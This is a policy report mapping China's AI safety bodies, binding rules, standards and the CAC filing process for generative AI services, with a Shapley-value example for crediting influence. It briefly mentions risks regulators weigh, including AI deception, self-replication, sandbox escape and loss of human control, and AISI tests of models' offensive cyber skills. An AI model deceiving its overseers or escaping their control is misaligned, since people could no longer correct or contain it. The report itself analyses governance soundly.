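# Mapping China's AI safety institutions: how much standards bodies and regulators matter for frontier AI

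## China's AI developers, its government and the kinds of rules it issues

China divides responsibility for AI safety among an internet regulator, several ministries, standards committees, industry associations and state-backed test laboratories. Commissions of the Chinese Communist Party rank above them. These bodies shape what a company must do before it offers an AI model to the public, which tests it runs and which dangers it tests for. Some can reject a product or punish its maker, while others write documents that companies are formally free to ignore.

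### The developers

Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, observes that the frontier in the United States is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. The best-known Chinese start-ups are DeepSeek, which grew out of a quantitative hedge fund; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which began at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. Alibaba makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has its own model family, as do Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, StepFun, MiniMax, the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

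"Dozens" may overstate how many developers a regulator has to watch closely. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 100 models were on show at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in 2025 and far fewer a year later, and it describes the field as well into consolidating.

Many of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek intends to keep doing so, while others decide model by model. Tencent released a preview of its Hy4 model under an open licence in August 2026 and promised the weights of the full version. Alibaba announced the same month that it would open a model from its top "Max" series for the first time, but in November it offered the next one, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by subscription and announced no plan to release the weights, according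 to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a South Korean comparison of the new models.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor users, ban some of them, add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others run, and users can remove the safeguards it trained in. An authority that wants to affect an open-weight model therefore has to act mostly before release.

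In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper, which covers only cyberattack skills, puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, all of them American. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models.

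The estimate rests on two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. In the second, the models had to carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks without help. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse.

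AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders that a real company might have. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. It also warns that the figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI compared open models with closed ones but did not cover Chinese companies' closed models, so its figure does not measure Chinese AI as a whole.

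Later evidence suggests a wider gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late 2026, gives a general lag of up to nine months, which it attributes to tighter limits on rented chips and new defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). That figure is a journalist's estimate rather than a test result. Still, the published estimates all put the gap at months rather than years. If they are roughly right, many of the dangerous skills that appear in American models will appear in Chinese ones within about a year, quite possibly in models that are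 free to download.

### Party, ministries and technical bodies

China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party has its own organs alongside the government's and holds the real political power. The bodies that make AI policy can be divided into three layers. Party commissions, chaired by senior leaders, set direction and give political approval. Below them, ministries and agencies write and enforce the rules. Institutes and committees attached to those agencies do the technical work, such as drafting standards and testing models. Sheehan notes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to this bureaucracy, that almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the middle layer and that the bodies above it seldom deal with detailed requirements. The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued the large development plans, including the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading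 AI through the economy.

Six bodies come up again and again:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet and data regulator, and the lead author and enforcer of the binding AI rules.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy, oversees industry standards and co-signs the CAC's AI rules.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner, which the leadership reportedly asked, after ChatGPT appeared, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.
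- National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) leads on AI safety standards and works under CAC guidance.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is MIIT's research and testing institute.
- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry association with close ties to CAICT.

This description simplifies the layers. The CAC belongs to two of them because it is both a regulator and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff. That gives it more direct access to the top leadership than most ministries have. By contrast, the leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and Sheehan could not establish how it works or how well.

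### From laws to pledges

In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng, a researcher at the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from hard measures, such as binding regulations, to soft ones, such as voluntary standards. The table lists the layers from hardest to softest. China's Legislation Law, Standardization Law and Administrative Penalty Law determine most of this order.

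| Instrument | Who issues it | Can the state punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Yes, with the full range of penalties, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Yes, with fines, closure or loss of a licence, but not detention |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or the CAC, often several bodies jointly | Yes. On its own authority a rule can create only warnings, public criticism and capped fines; heavier penalties must rest on a law or administrative regulation |
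| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or the market regulator with its authority | Yes, through the laws that oblige companies to comply |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration, under the market regulator | Not by itself |
| Industry standard | The ministry in charge of the sector, such as MIIT | Not by itself |
| Group standard | An industry association or similar body | No, though members may agree to follow it |
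| Technical document | A standards committee, such as TC260 | Not by itself |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, usually through an association such as the AIIA | No |

China's legislature has passed almost no laws on AI. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) records that the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. By the following year, a senior official of the legislature was suggesting that China apply its existing rules flexibly and try out local policies before legislating nationally. On 3 November 2026, an NDRC official said that the commission was speeding up work on legislation and safety standards to cover AI models from development to use, according to a Vietnamese report of the briefing, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Three days later the legislature's Standing Committee adopted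 several laws, but the list in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) contains no general AI law.

Departmental rules regulate AI where no specific law does. The CAC has taken the lead on rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. These rules are weaker than laws but draw force from existing ones. The 2023 generative AI rules, for instance, refer to the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law for penalties. A mandatory national standard on how to label content accompanies the labelling rule. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign businesses, names labelling as a main driver of tougher enforcement in 2026.

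Standards outnumber China's other kinds of AI rules. According to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), an MIIT vice minister said in August 2026 that there were nearly 200 "key" AI standards. Many of these have no bearing on safety, and the count reflects only how active the standards committees are.

A document's rank in the table is also a poor guide to its practical force. Before opening a generative AI service to the public, a developer must get CAC clearance through a procedure called filing (备案), and it has to assess the service's safety as part of its application. Ng reports that in 2024 these assessments largely followed a technical document from TC260, which ranks near the bottom of the table. Nobody could fine a company merely for departing from that document, but a company whose assessment fell short of it risked being unable to release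 its product, which may well be worse than a fine.

### What "safety" means in a Chinese rule

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for cybersecurity, national security, food safety and what the CAC calls "content security", meaning control over politically sensitive material. An "AI safety" rule may therefore require a company to keep its chatbot from discussing forbidden political topics, protect its servers from intruders, or check that a model will not escape human control. The title seldom shows which meaning applies, so one has to look at what the rule requires companies to test or prevent.

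For most of the past decade, the political sense of safety has come first. Sheehan attributes the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI to a wish to keep new technology from disrupting existing controls on online content. In July 2026, people close to the regulators similarly told Graylin and colleagues that safety in practice meant security and control of information, with little attention to chemical, biological and similar weapons. These were private conversations around a conference, so they are evidence only of a prevailing attitude.

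The meaning has been widening, though. Sheehan dates the change to roughly the last two years, in which the CAC and its subordinate bodies have taken up psychological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). Besides its five main categories of safety risk, the 2024 TC260 document already advised developers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it set no concrete tests for them. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) at WAIC. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, identifies this as his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically.

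Arcesati doubts that the phrase proves a concern with what AI researchers call alignment, the problem of making a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The neighbouring word "controllability" (可控), long used in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. These meanings can overlap, as they did in October 2026, when China proposed export controls on advanced AI and a commerce ministry spokesperson justified them by the technology's "safety and controllability". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the spokesperson on preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and keeping AI under human control. An analyst in the same article thinks the government is protecting industries in which China has a growing edge, and both readings may be correct.

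*Anquan* covers so much that a narrower term is necessary. Frontier risk means the risk of severe harm from frontier models, chiefly through help with weapons or cyberattacks, or through loss of human control over the system. Examples include a model that could guide a novice towards a biological weapon and a model that could copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. The term does not cover a chatbot that gives a banned account of Chinese history, however seriously the CAC may take it, or an unlabelled deepfake or a leak of customer data.

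China's October export draft has its own definition of frontier models. A model qualifies if it has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10^26 operations, or ranks in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that the draft would ban outright the export of systems with certain capabilities, including self-replication and escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test software. Because an export rule governs what leaves the country, it does not by itself oblige a developer to test for these capabilities, or to withhold a model that has them from use in China.

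Chinese developers seem unlikely to fill that gap unprompted. Graylin and colleagues found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already consider burdensome, and that loss of control is almost absent from their own priorities. If so, developers' work on frontier risks depends heavily on what the state's many bodies ask for. The CAC can keep a service off the market, but it has focused mostly on content. Frontier risks do appear in TC260's documents, though it cannot punish anyone who disregards them. Which of these bodies changes what frontier developers do?

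## How to map the institutions and measure their influence

A body's influence is the difference between what developers do and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so a researcher has to infer influence from evidence such as who signs the rules and who drafts the standards. A map of the institutions organises that evidence. Making one takes seven steps: defining the question, choosing the unit of analysis, listing the bodies, drawing the links between them, assigning their functions, rating their influence, and stating how certain the ratings are.

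### The question, the unit and the list

Maps of the field differ according to the question they were made to answer, as four examples show. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a review for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), looks for Chinese bodies that do the work of the American and British AI safety institutes. Sheehan drew his 2026 charts to identify which Chinese officials could join an AI dialogue with the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) examines whether either government has the machinery to carry out what such a dialogue might agree. Concordia AI surveys the whole field in its *State of AI Safety in China* report. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the report's 2026 edition, with an interactive companion site, on 14 July 2026.

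The same body can be placed very differently on these maps. Elmgren and Guest left the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) off their list of promising partners because of its central role in censorship, although they thought it would probably make any decision to block an unsafe model. Sheehan put it first for talks on mandatory testing. Both judgments can be right, but neither is a ranking of influence. To rank influence, a mapmaker needs to ask a different question, such as which bodies change the tests for frontier risks that a Chinese developer runs before releasing a model.

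The next choice is whether to count a ministry, a department, a committee or a person as one body. This choice matters for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents abroad as its AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China in international discussions and does not appear set up to test models. Its members include the ministry institute CAICT and two government-backed research institutes, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A map that shows CnAISDA beside its members counts the same people and test platforms twice. Sheehan heard that the association comes under the economic planner, the NDRC, but he could not tell whether it has any power that its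 members lacked before.

A chart of ministries would hide TC260's AI safety working group, WG9. TC260 works under CAC guidance, so WG9 would appear only as a small part of the CAC's territory. A chart of people would show that WG9 brings together staff from rival parts of the bureaucracy. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the group's chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 essay, calls WG9 "arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China."

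Once the unit is settled, the next step is to list the bodies, and Elmgren and Guest explain fully how they did this. They went through selected English-language work on Chinese AI governance, searched Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou in Mandarin, and ran similar searches on government websites. Their search terms combined "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They included a body if it belonged to the Chinese government or had close links with it, and if it worked on technical research (which includes testing models), standard-setting or cooperation. If such work was only a minor part of what the body did, they required more than one example of it.

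These criteria suit a search for official partners, but they exclude most university groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia's 2026 edition identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, up from 11 groups in Concordia's spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia also counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. More people are evidently studying the subject, but paper counts don't show whether any developer used the results.

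| Map | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Guest, 2024 | Government-linked bodies that do research, standards or cooperation on AI safety | Most universities and companies, bodies that only fund research, and everything founded since October 2024 |
| Sheehan, 2026 | Party commissions, ministries and their subordinate bodies, with the senior leader who oversees each | Some relationships, which he simplified or omitted on purpose, and most of the party commissions above the ministries |
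| Asia Society, 2026 | Chinese and American agencies sorted by five functions, with profiles of Chinese officials | Any measure of how far an agency changes what developers do |
| Concordia AI, 2026 | The wider field, including counts of papers and research groups | The counts do not measure funding, legal authority or use by developers |

The maps are less independent of one another than they look. Besides doing their own searches, Elmgren and Guest relied on Concordia's publications, Sheehan's earlier articles and a book chapter by the legal scholar Angela Zhang. The Asia Society cites Concordia's reports and the study of CnAISDA by Singer and colleagues. If Concordia overlooked a body, the others may well have missed it too. So a body's appearance on all four maps is weaker confirmation than four independent discoveries would be.

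### Links and functions

Outsiders can see four kinds of link between institutions: reporting lines, shared staff, joint signatures and drafting lists. Reporting lines are the easiest to draw and perhaps the easiest to misread. Sheehan uses dashed lines for every relationship other than direct reporting or control, and warns that their meaning varies. Some mark control that exists on paper but not in practice, and others mark the reverse. Shared staff, as in WG9, can reveal a working connection that the official hierarchy does not show, but not whether a vice-chair speaks for the institution that employs him.

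Joint signatures show which agencies had to agree to a rule. Sheehan notes that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023, which is some public evidence of the coordinating role that the leadership reportedly gave it but never announced. Signatures can also show how many agencies a subject touches. For example, the CAC and four other agencies issued the April 2026 rules on AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friends or partners. Signatures do not show who wrote the text or whether an agency that signed has done anything since.

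Drafting lists name the organisations that helped to write a standard. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) compared one such list with the 17 companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and found that 10 of them had contributed to the generative AI standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers and authorities therefore influence each other, since developers help to write the standards that authorities later apply to them. The lists don't show how much each organisation contributed, which could range from writing a chapter to attending one meeting.

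Once the links are mapped, the next step is to assign each institution its functions. Elmgren and Guest used three functions and credited CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy with all of them, TC260 with standards only, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance with cooperation only. Ranking institutions by number of functions would put TC260 near the bottom, even though developers preparing their safety assessments for the CAC in 2024 largely followed a TC260 document.

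Labels such as "safety testing" also need checking against the tests themselves. The Beijing Academy's test platform, FlagEval, has a category called "Safety and values". Elmgren and Guest found that it covers help with cyberattacks and crimes, but also content that "maliciously slanders the CCP". Giving the platform full credit for safety testing would therefore overstate its relevance to frontier risk, though the tests on cyberattacks deserve some credit.

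The Asia Society maps institutions by five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and political authorisation. These functions fit a government better than a safety institute. In China, it finds them spread across the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, the foreign ministry, which negotiates abroad, and the ministries of public security and state security, which enforce rules and gather intelligence on cyber threats. No single body both specialises in evaluating frontier risk and has authority across these fields.

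### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The people who know most about testing advanced models often have no power to act on what they find, and the agencies with that power lack the specialised skill to evaluate a frontier model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release, while the security agencies have more political weight but were not set up to test models. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT can run tests but cannot refuse to clear a product. The foreign ministry, which may lead international talks, lacks technical capacity and does not have the rank to direct the CAC or the security ministries.

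The description fits individual bodies better than it fits the Chinese state as a whole. A regulator does not need its own testers if it can order a test and trust the people who run it, and the CAC can draw on such people. TC260 writes test documents under the CAC's guidance, and the Asia Society itself notes that the CAC works with CNCERT when it clears generative AI services. The CAC has therefore largely combined expertise with authority on political content.

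The gap looks wider for frontier risks. The Asia Society found no sign that China's technical institutes have the links with cybersecurity, biosecurity and police bodies needed to test models under classified conditions. It also found no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with the leading developers as American testers do. Both judgments rest on a lack of public evidence, and a classified programme would leave little of it.

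### Six signs of influence

Influence itself is invisible, but six of its signs are at least partly measurable.

| Sign | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block or punish | Legal powers, signatories of binding rules, enforcement notices, refused releases | Companies often give way before any penalty, and officials can act in private |
| Authorship of the tests | Drafting units named in standards, published test questions, citations in later rules | Lists hide who did the writing, and the tests may concern only political content |
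| Technical skill | Published evaluations, research papers, specialist staff, budgets | Budgets seldom separate safety from other work, and skill may go unused |
| Access to top leaders | Reporting lines, posts that senior officials hold | Closeness does not show that leaders listened, or on what subject |
| Reach among developers | Members of an association, companies that take its tests | Companies may take part for marketing reasons |
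| Record of attention to frontier risk | Frontier risks named in documents, with tests or thresholds attached | A body can name a risk and still give it low priority |

Counting enforcement notices understates regulators' power to punish. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Z.ai built a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found. The company later removed the ledger from its website, which now says that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases instead. Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, and Colville takes the change as a sign of the government's hold over disclosure. Colville reports no fine or published order, so a count of penalties would have missed this case. Rules from 2025 also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

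Citations in later rules are better evidence of influence than a drafting list, because they show that somebody used the text. Sheehan reports that the risk list in the 2025 version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a voluntary guide to AI risks, has become the plan for batches of new technical standards. But later rules can omit the parts of a document that matter most for frontier risk. Elmgren and Guest found that when TC260 began to turn its 2024 testing document into a more authoritative national standard, the draft left out the earlier advice on long-term dangers such as deception. Counting citations alone would record this as a success for the earlier document.

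The questions in a test matter as much as who wrote them. The China Media Project examined a set of sample safety questions that one of the main drafters of the November 2025 standards helped write. Some test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Whoever writes such questions certainly influences developers, but not in how they handle frontier risk.

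Total budgets are a poor measure of skill. ChinaTalk notes that none of the large state-backed institutes is primarily a safety organisation. CAICT is a huge ministry think tank, and the Beijing Academy trains its own models. Only the money and staff assigned to safety would be informative, but the institutes rarely publish those figures separately. Access to leaders is also hard to interpret. Sheehan traces links from the NDRC to three of the most senior officials in the government, including the premier, but says he does not know how much influence those links provide.

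CAICT's safety tests show why an institution's influence is hard to measure. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute has invited Chinese companies to register for the tests. A long list of participants would prove that developers know CAICT and value its certificates, but not that they changed their models. Elmgren and Guest suspect that many companies take part because a good score helps them sell. Companies can also influence regulators. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* observes that the final rules on AI companions dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale. Comparing a draft with the final text is one of the few ways to detect such pressure, although the regulator may have changed its mind unprompted.

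A document can mention frontier risk without treating it as a priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI. The think tank ranked that risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Counting keywords would still put the report among the most safety-minded documents in China. A stricter measure would be whether a document sets a test, threshold or duty that somebody must meet.

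All six signs concern the institutions, so it also helps to look at what developers do. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result of their own, and only nine had one by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. If Chinese authorities were pressing developers hard to publish safety tests, the figure should be higher. The figure is poor evidence of how much companies test, because they may test in private or send results only to the authorities. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

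Adding the six signs into a single score would be a mistake because it would hide important differences between institutions. A body that can block any release but never considers frontier risk has little influence on that risk, however high it scores on other signs. A laboratory that works only on frontier risk may have no way to make developers act on its findings. Rating each sign separately shows these differences and which bodies supply what others lack, though bodies that depend on each other in this way are difficult to rank.

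### When two bodies need each other

Suppose we score how much developers test for frontier risks, using invented numbers. With only a regulator, developers score 4, because they fear a refusal but have to guess what to test. With only a standards body, they score 1, because a few companies follow a good test voluntarily. With both, they score 10. How much credit for the 10 should each body get?

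The answer changes with the order in which they arrive. If the regulator comes first, it adds 4 and the standards body then adds 6. If the standards body comes first, it adds 1 and the regulator adds 9. The Shapley value, a method from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages each body's contribution over the possible orders:

- Regulator: (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5
- Standards body: (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5

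Another way to get the same result is to start from what each achieves alone, which makes 5 in total. The other 5 exists only because both are there, and the method splits it equally: 4 + 2.5 for the regulator and 1 + 2.5 for the standards body. Changing the joint figure, while leaving the 4 and the 1 as they were, moves the shares a good deal:

| Both together | Regulator's credit | Standards body's credit | Regulator's share |
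|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 65% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 57.5% |

When the joint figure is 4, the standards body adds nothing once a regulator exists. At 5, the two bodies work side by side without helping each other. As the joint figure grows, each body's share approaches half, but the regulator always stays 3 points ahead because it achieves 3 points more alone. The joint figure therefore affects the size of each share but not which body ranks first.

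Nobody has measured any of these three quantities for China. A regulator came closest to working alone between the generative AI rules of 2023 and TC260's testing document of February 2024. That period lasted only months, and for part of it companies could consult an earlier draft of the document.

Averaging over orders is also only one way to measure influence. Without the regulator in the example, testing would fall from 10 to 1, a loss of 9. Without the standards body, it would fall from 10 to 4, a loss of 6. These losses fit the definition of influence as a difference made, and they are the right figures for someone deciding whether to strengthen or abolish one of the bodies. But they cannot serve as shares of the total, because each includes the full 5 that the bodies produce only in combination, so they add up to 15 instead of 10. Crediting each body with what it added when it historically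 arrived would give yet another result. If the regulator came first, it would be credited with 4 and the standards body with 6.

The problem gets much worse with more bodies. A full calculation for the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, TC260, CAICT and the industry alliance AIIA would need a figure for each of 63 possible combinations and an average over 720 orders of arrival. Treating TC260 as part of the CAC avoids the problem, because it leaves a single body with a score of 10 and nothing to divide, but it also removes the comparison between regulators and standards bodies.

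### Stating confidence

Influence can't be scored precisely, so a broad rating such as high, medium or low is more honest, provided it comes with a date, evidence and a level of confidence. Published rules give the CAC the power to keep a generative AI service off the market, so that claim deserves high confidence. The claim that the NDRC coordinates AI policy deserves less. The NDRC's place among the signatories is consistent with it, but the claim rests on what people in China have told outsiders. Sheehan calls parts of his own account of bureaucratic rivalry informed speculation. In Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), two long-standing analysts of Chinese technology policy treat it as an open question whether the CAC, the NDRC or some new body is in charge of AI safety.

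Ratings also go out of date quickly. Elmgren and Guest finished their review four months before CnAISDA appeared. In August 2025, IAPS updated its summary page, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, to note that the new network consisted mostly of institutions already in the paper. The three maps from 2026 are also out of date. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter reported a third version of TC260's framework and, separately, that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. A rating of the CAC's attention to frontier risk based only on those maps would probably now be too low.

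## How the Cyberspace Administration clears AI services for release

Officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) spoke more openly about frontier risk in 2026, but the agency's power over developers comes from the filing procedure, which it built to control online content. How much influence the procedure gives the CAC over frontier risk depends on what the filing examines and how much of a developer's work it covers.

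### From recommendation algorithms to AI companions

Xi Jinping used to chair the Party commission that the CAC serves. Sheehan describes the agency as focused on content and ideology, and as largely domestic in outlook. Politics was only one motive for its first AI rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, also responded to public complaints about price discrimination by online shops and about algorithms that exploited delivery workers, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The duties listed in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm guide to the CAC's rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026), include a ban on unreasonable price differences and an option for users to turn off personalised recommendations.

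The 2022 rules also created a registry of algorithms. Providers must register an algorithm if their service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that people could use it to spread opinions or organise. The same phrase now determines which generative AI services need clearance. At first the registry was no barrier to release, because companies could register after launch. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes the article of the rules that gives them ten working days to report the type of algorithm, its field of use and their own assessment of it. The CAC did not publish the registry's full details, so the Carnegie Endowment (2022) studied the online instruction manual to learn how the registry worked.

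Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. They cover synthetic text, speech, music, images and virtual characters. They also extended the registry to companies that supply the technology, so a model developer could no longer leave all the registration to the customers that run the services.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and remain the main rule for chatbots. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity, as the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes. The measures also include data protection duties, but they do not mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

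The CAC's newest binding rule goes well beyond political content. The CAC issued the measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They mainly address AI companions and the psychological harm these may cause. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must also manage security from deployment to the end of the service and may not give users' conversations to third parties.

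Concordia AI compared the final measures with the draft the CAC published in December 2025. The draft applied to all human-like AI, whereas the final measures apply only to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and expressly exclude tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency, for example when a user spoke of suicide. The final measures instead require the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which probably needs far fewer staff.

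But the CAC tightened the draft's rules for children. It banned virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors and made parental consent compulsory for users under 14. It also replaced the draft's single "minor mode" with separate modes for different ages.

The CAC took about four months to turn the draft into a binding rule on a kind of harm it had not regulated this way before. It could presumably act as quickly on a frontier risk if the leadership wanted it to.

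### How a filing works

The 2023 measures give little detail about the procedure. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. For the filing, the article refers to the 2022 rules, under which companies report after launch. The need for clearance before launch therefore seems to come largely from how the CAC applies the article. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, calls the measures "relatively abstract". ChinaTalk found that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing, and its sources sometimes contradicted one another. Experiences vary, but most applications seem to follow a similar course.

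A company first determines which of two procedures applies. It needs a filing (备案) if it developed the model, fine-tuned it or hosts it independently. If its product only calls a model that has already cleared a filing, it needs a lighter registration (登记), according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that helps companies comply. *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, also from AppInChina, warns that a generative feature can require clearance even if it is a minor part of a larger app.

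A company that files a generative AI service also has to enter its algorithm in the older registry. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "dual filing" requirement, under which the company files the algorithm with the central CAC and the service with the provincial office.

The company then tests its own model, using question banks and pass marks from a national standard, and reports the results in a security self-assessment. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says the test set has more than 2,000 questions. So the regulator judges the service largely on evidence the company produced, although the company does not choose the tests.

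According to the consultancy, the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews the application first, and the national CAC then reviews it again. The CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) is consistent with this. Companies apply through their local office, but a filing is complete only when the national office accepts it. Local offices handle registrations themselves. Published accounts do not make clear how much officials, or the emergency response team CNCERT that assists them, repeat the company's tests or add their own.

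ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* estimates the waiting time at two to five months, with large variations between cases, and Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's city government claimed in February 2026 to have cut its average to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance. Beijing had cleared 216 models by then, more than any other place in China. The city has an interest in looking efficient, but local officials who compete to attract AI companies also have a reason to speed up reviews.

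Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, knows of no publicly disclosed refusal. It says that officials deal with gaps in an application through consultation beforehand rather than rejecting it outright. The firm sells help with filings, which makes it a weak source for this, but the claim fits Beijing's one-to-one guidance. If it is right, the CAC's power shows mainly in delays and in changes that companies make before approval, which leave little public record. For a developer whose rivals release new models every few months, a long delay may do nearly as much harm as a refusal.

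Once a service is public, its provider must show which cleared model the service uses and the model's filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on the product's information page.

### What the numbers and penalties show

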